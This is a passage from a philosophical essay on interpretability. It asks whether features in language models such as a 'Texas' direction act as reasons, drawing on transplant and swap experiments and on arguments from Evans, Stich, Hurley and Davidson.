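### What training decides

AFGW might seem to recombine information only because its records are divided between modules. To check this, He and Wu trained two models in which the source could read both sets of records, so it could send either the holder's name or the finished answer. The models differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the receiver's location records throughout training, so only the source could work out the answer.

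With the records intact, the two models answered 512 and 510 of 512 questions correctly, and both did badly without the workspace. An ordinary transplant changed the answer to the donor's in all 512 cases in both models. With a three-answer donor, the model trained on scrambled records always gave the donor's answer, which indicates relaying, and the other always gave the combined answer, which indicates recombining. Changing the location records directly confirmed both results. The relaying model's answers followed the source's copy of the records, and the recombining model's followed the receiver's.

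Only the choice of donor separated the two models. This supports a remark in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), that this choice largely defines the task. When He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records in only a quarter of the two-step training examples, four more models relayed most or all of their answers. We therefore can't tell from a network's layout or accuracy whether it combines a message with other information or only relays it. A message may even have almost no effect. In another workspace model, where a single module could read all the records, replacing the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers.

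Ablation can also miss real use. He and Wu added a second route between the two modules that read records and trained two such models with the workspace switched off on half of the examples. Afterwards, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was switched off. Yet transplanting a message through it produced 76 and 134 new combined answers, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" could hide a model's use of "Texas" from ablation in the same way.

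### Evidence from larger models

He and Wu also applied the transplant and the test of redirected search to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name, then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for that name. Transplanting the internal representation of a different name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The donor's own answer appeared in 11 cases, up from 5. Of the 72 answers that changed, 70 passed both versions of the search test, which here altered the pattern of attention to the table.

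This is good evidence that the method works outside AFGW. But the model had already written the name into the conversation, and the researchers knew where to find it. In the Dallas case, "Texas" never appears in the text, so researchers also have to find where the model represents it and which later stages use it.

He and Wu built on earlier experiments with larger models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave 18 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, questions about a text, such as which city a story is set in. They copied the activity at the last token from one prompt into a run on another. When they copied it from the middle layers, the model applied the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the model gave this combined answer at least 70% of the probability it gave the right answer in a normal run.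 In Pythia-2.8b, copying from the late layers reproduced the first prompt's answer.

The same token can hold information the model has yet to use and, a few layers later, a finished answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two people fill containers with drinks. The right answer to one story was "coffee" and to the other "tea". Copying the last token's activity from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was right for neither. After layer 56, the same operation gave "tea". Content that is only passed on at one point in the network may therefore have been combined with other information earlier.

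The model answered "beer" because the copied activity pointed to a drink's place in the order of the story, and beer held that place in the recipient story. The model had combined the transplanted state with the new story, but the state stood for something like "the first drink" rather than tea. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed prompts that separate such cases. The recipient prompt begins "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie", and the question is what Tim loves (tea). In the donor prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. After a transplant, the answer "jam" suggests that the model looked up the second person, and "ale" suggests that it looked up Ann.

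The output "pie" could be a relayed answer, or it could come from a pointer to the word "pie", which the model still has to find in the prompt. To tell which, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the recipient prompt. The transplant did not produce "cod" at the layer just before retrieval, but it did one layer later. So when a transplant produces the donor's answer, it does not always mean that the answer itself was relayed.

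Transplanting activity from one problem to another can show whether a model combines an intermediate result with other information or only passes on a finished answer, provided that the recipient's original answer, the donor's answer and the answer predicted from combining all differ. An arithmetic experiment in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows why. Suppose a problem asks for k + b, where b is an intermediate result. The recipient has k = 2 and b = 5, and the donor has k = 4 and b = 3, so both answers are 7. If the model carries b forward separately, transplanting the donor's b should give 2 + 3 = 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing all the activity at the five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer gave the predicted number in at most 0.3% of pairs. But because both problems had the same answer, passing on the donor's finished answer would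 have looked like no change. When Shalev Merin used pairs with different answers, the donor's answer appeared in about 8% of them, so the model may have carried a finished answer forward weakly.

Another way to avoid relay is to use a donor that contains no question. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat these facts almost perfectly, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that needed one as an intermediate step, such as who is head of state of that person's country. With facts they already had, they correctly answered about half of such questions. In a quarter to a half of their errors, they gave the intermediate step itself, answering "Japan" when the question was about a head of state.

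Shi then replaced the activity at the phrase for "that person's country" with the original model's activity on a sentence like "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the teaching method, to about 55%. The neutral sentence contains no answer to pass on. Its activity may include facts about Japan, perhaps even the head of state, but the model still had to select the fact that answered the question. A model can therefore hold information in a form that it can output but not combine with other things it has learned.

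### Back to Texas

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers took their "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, to which the answer was "Sacramento". The swap should therefore produce "Sacramento" whether the model passed on the Oakland prompt's answer or combined California with the Dallas prompt's request for a capital. Taking the features from a question about the largest city in the state containing Oakland would distinguish the two. "Los Angeles" would then mean that the model had passed on the answer to the Oakland question, "Sacramento" that it had combined California with the request for a capital, and "Austin" that the swap had no effect.

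There is already some evidence of recombination. Inhibiting the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", which would be odd if the "Texas" features had only been carrying "Austin". Swapping "spider" for "ant" also did not bring in an answer from another prompt, since the directions used came from general text, though those directions could still have overlapped with the directions for the numbers. He and Wu describe workspace-like representations in large models, such as the J-space, as the natural next target for their tests.

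### Is a lookup enough?

A telephone exchange would pass the three-answer test too. Suppose the routing table in one exchange sends 916 to Sacramento, and the table in a second exchange sends it to Boston. If we replace the area code of a call to Austin in the first exchange with the 916 from a call in the second, the call goes to Sacramento. The first exchange has combined the new code with its own table, but it still has no reason for connecting the call.

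The message in AFGW works much like the area code, since it selects which record the receiver reads. The receiver therefore uses the message's content and doesn't just relay it. But someone who learns that Bill has the football can do more than look up where Bill is. She can infer that Jeff no longer has it, or doubt the report when she hears that Bill has been at sea all week. A state that only selects a record seems too limited to be a consideration for the system.

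A model's seemingly general ability to combine a question with a story can also depend partly on components that each work for only one word. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that helped retrieve a story's city only if the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. I don't think this counts heavily against the model, because the neurons behind a person's inference might be just as specialised. The number of different inferences the same content can support matters more.

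## Does the same feature serve many tasks?

Jess's belief that her father is in hospital can lead her to drive there, cancel dinner, ring her brother and look for her father's insurance papers. If some state in Jess could only make her drive to the hospital, we would hesitate to call it a belief about her father. If a language model's "Texas" feature serves as a reason, it should likewise also help the model with questions that aren't about capitals.

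### The rat and the poison

This way of separating beliefs from other states comes from Gareth Evans. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. The state behind this behaviour only keeps the rat away from the food, though we might casually call that state a belief that the food is poisonous. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may also avoid it, but she could instead keep it from her family, serve it to them, take a little more each day to build up immunity, or take just enough to get out of an obligation. In Evans's phrase, her belief is "at the service of" many possible projects, and what she does with it depends on what else she believes and wants.

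Wright imagines a rat that keeps its young away from the food, moves it to a rival's feeding place and puts some in an experimenter's tea. Saying that such a rat had a belief would start to explain what it does.

Some knowledge, such as John Campbell's example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, seems to have few uses. Wright replies that this knowledge would still explain different behaviour if the person's other beliefs and desires were different. She might use it to pass an exam or to spoil the ending for a friend. So the range of things a belief could help with matters more than how often anyone uses it.

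Evans also proposed the generality constraint, a condition on having concepts. Anyone who can think that Dallas is large and that Austin is hot must also be able to think that Dallas is hot and that Austin is large. Drayson's *The fragmented mind* explains why states inside a person need not meet this condition. A vision scientist may explain how a child sees depth by saying that the child's visual system has information about retinal disparity, the small difference between the images in her two eyes. The child can't think about retinal disparity. The constraint applies to her as a thinker, not to the parts of her visual system. A feature that helps with only one task could therefore still represent something, but it would be more like the child's information about disparity than like a belief.

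### One cause behind many answers

A system can answer many questions correctly without using any one state to answer them all. Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately, while another has a state for each word, or 20 in all. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if "a" is a name for John, the second speaker's state for "a" helps explain how she understands all ten sentences about him. Evans suggested two kinds of evidence for a shared state. A speaker who has such states should understand a new sentence as soon as she knows its parts, and if an illness damages her state for "a", she should stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once.

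Martin Davies developed this idea into a requirement he called causal systematicity. Suppose a system's inferences follow a pattern. For example, whenever it takes a city to be in Texas, it draws conclusions that hold for cities in Texas. The process is causally systematic with respect to this pattern if a single state or mechanism helps to cause all of these inferences. If each inference had a separate cause, an observer could still see the pattern, but nothing in the system would correspond to it.

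One objection is that this requirement puts networks that spread information over many units in the same class as lookup tables. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking for directions in a network's activity instead of separate parts. A direction may involve thousands of neurons, but researchers can still change it as a single thing.

A common cause isn't enough for a belief, however. Evans used common causes to explain tacit knowledge of a language, which he thought was not belief at all. A speaker's state for "a" contributes to ten sentences, but as Wright points out, it serves only one project, working out what sentences mean. The rat's state also has only one use. A good test therefore has to vary what the system does with the content, as well as the sentences in which the content appears.

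### The procedure

The Dallas experiment tested all five swaps on questions about a capital. To find out whether "Texas" serves other tasks, researchers could repeat exactly the same swap, such as "California" for "Texas", while the model answers different questions about the state containing Dallas.

| Question | Normal answer | Answer that "California" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Austin | Sacramento |
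| Largest city | Houston | Los Angeles |
| Postal abbreviation | TX | CA |
| State bird | Mockingbird | California quail |

If the feature only helps the model name capitals, the swap should produce "Sacramento" and leave the other three answers alone. If every question draws on the feature, all four answers should change. Let x₁ to xₙ be the prompts, and let gᵢ(c′) be the correct answer to question i when the content is c′. The score for one swap is

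reuse = (number of questions for which y(xᵢ | do(F = c′)) = gᵢ(c′)) / n

After checking that the model knows the answers for both states, the researchers must choose one swap in advance and use it for every question. If they searched for a new direction for each question, they might find one Texas direction that works for capitals and another that works for birds. Every swap would then succeed even though the tasks shared no feature.

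An average over many features may not show whether any single feature serves all the tasks. Suppose researchers test ten features on four questions each, and half of the swaps succeed. Five features might work for all four questions and five for none, or every feature might work for two. Only the first case includes features that serve all the tasks.

### Sixteen functions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that apply different functions to the same item, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They swapped the direction for "France" with the direction for "China", and the same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent.

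The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four functions. Four items allow 12 swaps from one item to another, so the 16 functions gave 192 trials.

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

The swaps worked for some months and for few animals. When the researchers doubled the strength of the swap, the total rose to 101.

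The result for countries is strong evidence of reuse. Only six trials failed, so at least six of the 12 swaps gave the right answer under all four functions. That would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate representation of France for each kind of question.

The failures are less informative. The model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item, and the answer for the new item often appeared further down its list of likely words. Some swaps may have been too weak, which would explain why doubling them helped. Success also depended on how strongly the original item's direction was present before the swap, because exchanging "March" and "June" changes very little if the activity contains hardly more "March" than "June". The original item's direction was strongest for countries and weakest for number words.

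Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the complete failure with number words. The model may work with small whole numbers outside the J-space, the part of its activity made of concepts it is ready to put into words. Or its working representation of these numbers may not line up with the directions for the words "two" or "three", in which case the researchers swapped the wrong directions.

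If the directions were misaligned, the model's representation of "three" might serve all four functions as well as "France" does. If the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, the four functions could still share a representation of each number somewhere else, or the model could have a separate routine for each function, like the speaker who learned 100 sentences one by one. Neither explanation lets us conclude that the number's content plays no role.

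Numbers in general do not seem to be the problem. In another of the study's experiments, the model had to say how many characters were in a line of text. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of that number instead, the same swap changed "F" to "S". So a number can serve at least two tasks through the lens directions. However, these numbers were larger and the model had worked them out itself, whereas the number words were already in the prompt. To decide between the two explanations, researchers could build a representation of "three" without the lens, as they did for "China", and repeat the swaps.

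### The same content in other words

A feature might serve many tasks but only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Someone who knows that a food is poisonous still believes it when the label says "toxic". Likewise, if a feature represents the consideration that a city is in Texas, it should serve those tasks whether the prompt mentions "Texas", "the Lone Star State" or only Dallas.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in a test of "reasoning features", which are features that are active when a text contains reasoning. They are not considerations on which a model reasons, but there is the same danger of mistaking a phrase for the content it expresses. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, must not respond to cue words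 such as "therefore" alone, and must stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased.

One study tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the researchers took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the features that stayed inactive, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed them. No feature met all the criteria for a reasoning feature.

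Ma and colleagues suggest that the method for finding features may be partly responsible. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a combination of features, with a penalty that discourages it from using many at once. Suppose the activity during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that accompanies most reasoning, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. If the penalty has strength λ, the share of the varied part's energy (its squared length) that the features retain is, on average, at most

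√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5. If the variation covers 16 directions, then u = 1 and the features can retain at most 48% of its energy. With 144 directions, u = 3 and the limit falls to 0.3%. The cue keeps three quarters of its strength in both cases. A feature that seems to detect reasoning may therefore detect little more than "wait". Ma and colleagues use this simplified model to motivate their experiments, not to describe everything that happens in training.

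Only part of this test applies to "Texas". If we insert the word "Texas" into a recipe, a Texas feature should become active, because the recipe now mentions Texas. The paraphrase requirement still applies, but a single failure shouldn't be decisive, because several features may cover different wordings between them, as the "Texas" features in the Dallas experiment seem to do. We should therefore apply the requirement to the whole group that researchers swap. The group should be active under every wording, and swapping it should have the same effect each time.

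Some evidence suggests that contents can meet this stronger requirement. Gurnee and colleagues represented "China" without the lens by averaging over varied hints, so the representation is unlikely to depend on one phrase. Swapping the J-space part of this representation worked on most prompts, although the experiment didn't compare different wordings of the same question.

### Answers with and without written reasoning

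A model can often answer a question immediately or write out its reasoning first. If the same features support the answer in both cases, that would be another kind of reuse. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions, including arithmetic and logic problems.

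They ran each question with and without written reasoning and used a single sparse autoencoder to list the features active where the model gives its answer. Then they removed the features common to both runs from the run without reasoning, and measured how much less probable the answer became:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of features active in only one run, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. When the overlap was above its median, the drop was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect if the two were unrelated.

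The study gives a good reason not to infer a common cause from overlap alone, but it is weaker evidence that the shared features carry considerations. Wang and colleagues examined the point at which the model is about to answer, and used only questions to which it gave the same answer both times. Some of the shared features may therefore have stood for that answer. If a model is about to choose option B, removing a "B" feature will make B less likely, whatever led to the choice. Reaching the same answer by two routes is also a less varied test than using one piece of information for different purposes.

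### Is it only a shared code?

An area code can also serve many tasks in a telephone exchange, even though the exchange has no reasons. The exchange might use 512 to route a call, set its price and display the local time at the other end. If we replaced 512 with 916, all three operations would use the new code correctly. The call would go to Sacramento at the California rate, and the displayed time would be two hours earlier.

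Grammar provides a similar case inside a language model. Whether a subject is plural affects the choice between "is" and "are", between "this" and "these", and later between "it" and "they". A network could usefully represent this once and use it in many components. Changing that feature would then correctly change several words. But the plural subject isn't an English speaker's reason for saying "they are", just as a rule of grammar isn't her reason for rejecting "the child seems sleeping".

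Wright raises a related objection to Evans. Suppose a single brain state underlies a speaker's understanding of all ten sentences containing "a". We could record this by listing what the 100 sentences mean and adding a claim about neurophysiology. The evidence would not require us to describe the state itself as being about John.

Swaps are better evidence than the learning and loss that Evans had in mind. Damage to any shared component would spoil all the answers that depend on it, but replacing the "France" feature with the "China" feature changes each answer to the one that is true of China. The simplest description of that result mentions China, which supports the claim that the feature has content. The result doesn't show that the content serves as a reason, since the simplest description of what the area code 916 does in the telephone exchange also mentions Sacramento.

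One could try to distinguish considerations from grammatical codes by how widely the network reads them. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the perceptron layers respond to different directions. In the middle of the network, these layers amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also sorted features into six equal groups by how closely they matched the J-space, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input. By chance, each group would have had about 17% of the matches, but at the peak the closest group had 42% and the furthest had 6%. Features far from the J-space were mostly grammatical or clerical, such as one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

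So nameable concepts seem to be more widely available than the typical grammatical feature. But a particular grammatical feature could still be an exception, and a code doesn't become a reason just because more processes use it. Evans's example suggests a better distinction. The person who knows about the poison can use the same belief to protect one person and harm another, whereas choosing "are", "these" and "they" all serves one goal, producing a grammatical sentence. By this standard, the 16 functions are less varied than they look, because each returns a fact about an item. Stich's requirement that a belief be able to combine with almost any other belief is even stricter.

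### Reasons tied to one context

If we demand too much variety, however, we may exclude creatures that do act for reasons. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can occupy "islands of practical rationality". Suppose a monkey sees that A dominates B and that B dominates C, infers that A dominates C, and uses this sensibly in pursuing various goals. The same monkey might be unable to make the same kind of inference about which trees have more fruit. Hurley's argument requires only that such a monkey be possible. It would still have reasons for what it does around other monkeys.

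On Hurley's view, acting for a reason requires an agent to combine its ends flexibly with different means and to be able to make mistakes. It doesn't require the unlimited recombination that the generality constraint describes.

Experiments with rats show that new information can affect one behaviour before another. When researchers make sugar unpleasant to rats by pairing it with nausea, the rats immediately become less likely to approach the place where it arrives, but they keep pressing a lever for sugar until they have encountered it again. Yet pressing looks more like acting for a reason, because rats press less when pressing stops producing food but keep approaching the usual place even when doing so prevents food from arriving. So we can't tell which behaviour is more rational by finding out which one is affected by more information.

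People, too, are much better at noticing a broken conditional rule when breaking it amounts to cheating on a social agreement than in many other cases with the same logical form. We don't conclude that they lacked a reason when they caught the cheat. The models that Shi taught new facts may be similar, since they could repeat a person's new citizenship but often failed to use it to answer another question.

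Hurley also denies that the structure of an agent's reasoning must match the structure of its brain. A network could be a reliable "bowl of spaghetti" and still support rational behaviour. If so, Claude might use the fact that Dallas is in Texas for many tasks but rely on different features each time. None of those features would pass the test, but that wouldn't show that the model as a whole lacks the reason. The test is still useful for finding out whether a particular feature carries the consideration.

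In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny replies to Hurley's journal article *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003). He agrees that there are many intermediate cases between a rational agent and a creature of habit, but doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing them. If he is right, "reason" and "causal step" may both describe some features poorly, in which case a score would be more informative than a pass or a fail.

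Hurley's argument still allows a test to require some reuse, since Hurley thinks it implausible that a creature could act for a reason without being able to generalise it at all. A defensible test would therefore check for reuse within a domain. Researchers would fix a feature or group of features in advance, check it under different wordings, and make the same swap in tasks that use the content for different purposes. If the swap works across many of these tasks, that is evidence that one state carries the content and that the feature isn't just a trigger for a single answer, though it doesn't rule out a shared code. A feature that fails outside the domain could still serve as a reason in one context, but a feature that affected only the naming of capitals would fail even by Hurley's standard.

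## Does the feature work together with goals and beliefs?

Jess would not drive to the hospital just because she believes her father is there. She also has to want to see him and believe that the hospital will let her in. If she hears on the way that visiting hours have ended, she may turn round, even though she still believes he is there. A feature could serve many tasks and still have effects that nothing else in the system can alter. To find out whether it works as one consideration among others, we have to change the others and see whether its effects change.

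### States that beliefs cannot reach

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) identifies two differences between beliefs and the subdoxastic states that help to produce them. People can usually say what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Stich calls this second property inferential integration.

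Stich imagines that every English speaker's language system stores a grammatical rule, r, and that a linguist has also come to believe r by studying English. Both the linguist and an ordinary speaker now learn that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker won't, even though her language system uses r whenever she listens to someone. Her stored rule can lead to beliefs about what people have said and which sentences are grammatical, but to little else.

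Depth perception works similarly. Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must register the difference between the two eyes' images, but the state that does so leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other visual matters. Beliefs have even less effect on that state. If an experimenter told a woman that a dot on her left retina was slightly displaced, she might believe it, but her visual system would not enter the corresponding state.

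In Stich's third example, Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Stich admits that this case is less clear, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them. But a man who believed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger unless he had noticed her pupils. If he had not noticed them, their size would explain his preference without being a consideration he could use.

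The Chomsky example suggests an experiment on the "Texas" feature. Researchers could give a model an arbitrary rule, such as "If the state containing Dallas borders Mexico, answer 7; otherwise answer 4", then replace the "Texas" feature with "Georgia". The answer should change from 7 to 4. Training is very unlikely to have linked Texas with 7, so success would show that the feature's content can combine with a premise that is new to the model. An engineer would have to reprogram a telephone exchange before it could follow a new rule of this kind, whereas the model would get the rule from the prompt.

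### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman's view, as Stich reconstructs it, would remove the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Harman held that we use cues such as overlapping surfaces to infer how far away things are, and that this inference starts from retinal stimulation. If inference is a relation between beliefs, then retinal stimulations are beliefs too. By the same argument, any feature from which a network infers an answer would be a belief.

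Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He argues that the old boundary around belief separates states that behave differently, so if we called them all beliefs, we would need a new word for the integrated ones.

Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver is supposed to believe. The belief can't be that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because she may know nothing about retinas. Harman suggests that the belief's content may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that the content is easy enough to state, and the difficulty comes from insisting that she believes it.

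Stich's reply seems right, and it limits what experiments on recombination can show. A network can compute a new answer from a feature's content even if that content is available for no other purpose, as the visual system does when it computes depth.

### Integration by degrees

Some human attitudes don't fall clearly on either side of Stich's boundary. An employer may sincerely believe that women are as good at engineering as men but give lower marks to applications with women's names on them. Psychologists would say he has an implicit attitude. Neil Levy argues that such attitudes have propositional content, as beliefs do, but respond to evidence and to other attitudes in too fragmented a way to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements".

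*A patchier picture still* objects that Levy's view requires a significant gap between the most responsive implicit attitude and the least responsive belief. But many implicit attitudes respond to evidence, and some ordinary beliefs respond to it rather poorly. Drayson discusses an example from David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, which were active in different situations. They were still beliefs, so a test of integration shouldn't require a feature to combine with every goal and belief.

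Language models show similar gaps. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses how Meng and colleagues changed a fact stored in the language model GPT-J. The altered model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The new information combined with a traveller's goal but did not support a simple inference from Rome to the tower.

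A model may also represent the same information in two forms, only one of them well integrated. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in various languages, and the researchers swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency used before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

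Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, but it affected only some of the answers. The information that kept the prose in Spanish behaved like an English speaker's stored grammar, while the representation the researchers swapped could combine with questions about authors and money. So whether "the passage is in Spanish" is a consideration for the model depends on which representation we mean and what the model is using it for.

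### Adding a goal

On Davidson's account, a reason for acting pairs a belief with a want. "Texas" favours "Austin" only if the model is trying to name the capital, and if it is trying to give a wrong answer, the same fact counts against "Austin". This suggests a test with two halves:

1. Keep the factual feature fixed and change the goal. The action should change to the one that the old fact and the new goal support.
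2. Keep the goal fixed and change the factual feature. The action should change to the one that the new fact and the old goal support.

The test is more informative if researchers also change both together. Suppose Jess has an errand at the hospital and another at her father's house, but time for only one.

| | She wants to see her father | She wants to avoid him |
|---|---|---|
| She believes he is at the hospital | Hospital | House |
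| She believes he is at home | House | Hospital |

Neither her belief nor her want settles where she goes, because each supports a different errand depending on the other. This rules out a simple kind of network in which the fact and the goal each push the output in a fixed direction. Let f be +1 if the network represents the father as at the hospital and −1 if it represents him as at home. Let g be +1 for the goal of seeing him and −1 for the goal of avoiding him. In the simple network, the score for the hospital minus the score for the house is

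αf + βg + γ

where α and β are the strengths of the two pushes and γ is any standing preference. The network should choose the hospital when f and g are both +1 and when they are both −1. The difference must then be positive in both cases, and adding the two cases together gives 2γ > 0. In the other two cases the difference must be negative, and adding those gives 2γ < 0. Both can't be true, so no choice of strengths will work.

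An ordinary swap does not rule out this kind of network. In Nanda's "Frenchness" example, the model only adds two features together, but changing either one would still change the answer in the right way.

A feature can pass all four cases without serving as a reason. A staircase light with a switch at each end follows the same pattern, because flipping either switch always changes the light, but the switches don't represent anything. Researchers therefore need independent evidence that the two states represent a fact and a goal, and they should test many facts and goals. If they change the goal by rewriting the prompt, they should also check that the factual feature is as active as before, because the new instructions may have changed it too.

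### What makes a state a goal

Philosophers distinguish descriptive states, which carry information about the world and can be true or false, from directive states, such as desires and intentions, which shape what a system does and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Blueprints are directive when a builder uses them to decide where to put a wall, as are the painted footprints that mark where travellers should stand in an airport scanner.

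Ward argues that many directive states are merely "triggers", which reliably bring about one kind of behaviour without representing anything. A motor neuron in the spine makes a muscle contract when it fires, but it does not represent a command to contract. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. Jess's desire to see her father qualifies, because it could lead her to drive or, if the car won't start, to take a bus. A feature that always makes a model write "B" would be a trigger. To count as a goal, it would have to help produce the same outcome by different means as circumstances changed.

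Intentions have to meet further conditions. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) summarises Michael Bratman's view that an intention stores the result of deliberation so that a person can act on it later. Storing a decision would be of little use unless the person was also committed to it. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, applies similar conditions to language models and discusses them in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Believing that there is beer in the fridge differs from intending to put some there, because the intention leads a person to make its content true. Williams looks for directive function, planning and commitment. He expects that whether a state counts as an intention will be a matter of degree, since it may have some of these features without the others.

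### Planned rhymes

The rhyme ending that Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned is a good candidate for an intention-like state. Swapping the planned ending from "fight" to "light" changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning" but did not change the first line. If we treat the planned ending as a goal, this result meets the first half of the test.

The second half would keep "light" as the planned ending and change the facts. If the first line were about a baker going home at night instead of a soldier marching, the words before "light" should change to suit the baker. Until someone tries this, the result shows that a goal affects the choice of means, but not that a goal and a fact determine that choice together.

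In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) also changed rhymes by adding a vector to the model's activity at the end of the preceding line, and this affected the words leading up to the rhyme. They found such implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, so a planned ending that guides earlier words is probably too common to distinguish the most capable models from much simpler ones.

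### Repeat or switch

An experiment on simple choices comes closer to the full test. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then answer with one letter. In the happy version, the lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation", and the model chose A. In the sad version, the lens showed "switch" and "change", and the model chose B. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens.

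The researchers then swapped the strategy directions between the two prompts. The choice changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. This is good evidence that the strategy features influenced the choice. They may have represented "switch", which the model combined with the fact that its last choice was A, or they may have acted as triggers for the letter B.

Histories that end in B would distinguish these possibilities:

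| Last choice | Strategy put in place | Choice if the model combines them | Choice if the strategy triggers a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeat | A | A |
| A | Switch | B | B |
| B | Repeat | B | A |
| B | Switch | A | B |

The experiment covers the first two rows, where the predictions are the same. The lens showed "switch" and not "B", which favours combination because the researchers derived the lens from general text and not from this task. But testing the last two rows would be more decisive, and would also show whether "switch" can be decoupled from a particular behaviour, as Ward requires.

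Even a complete success would leave the goal in Davidson's pair untested. The model plans to "switch" after taking account of the outcome, presumably because it treats happiness as something to pursue. Researchers could change that goal by telling the model to aim for sadness. The happy outcome should then produce "switch", and the sad one should produce "repeat".

### Facts that do not reach the action

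A system may represent a fact and have a goal but still fail to combine them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to move one cell at a time through a small grid written as text to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The study covers 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

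The researchers trained probes to read the model's location, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made. The belief-action gap compares the move it chose, a, with the best available move:

gap = max over a′ of E[V(T(s, a′))] − E[V(T(s, a))]

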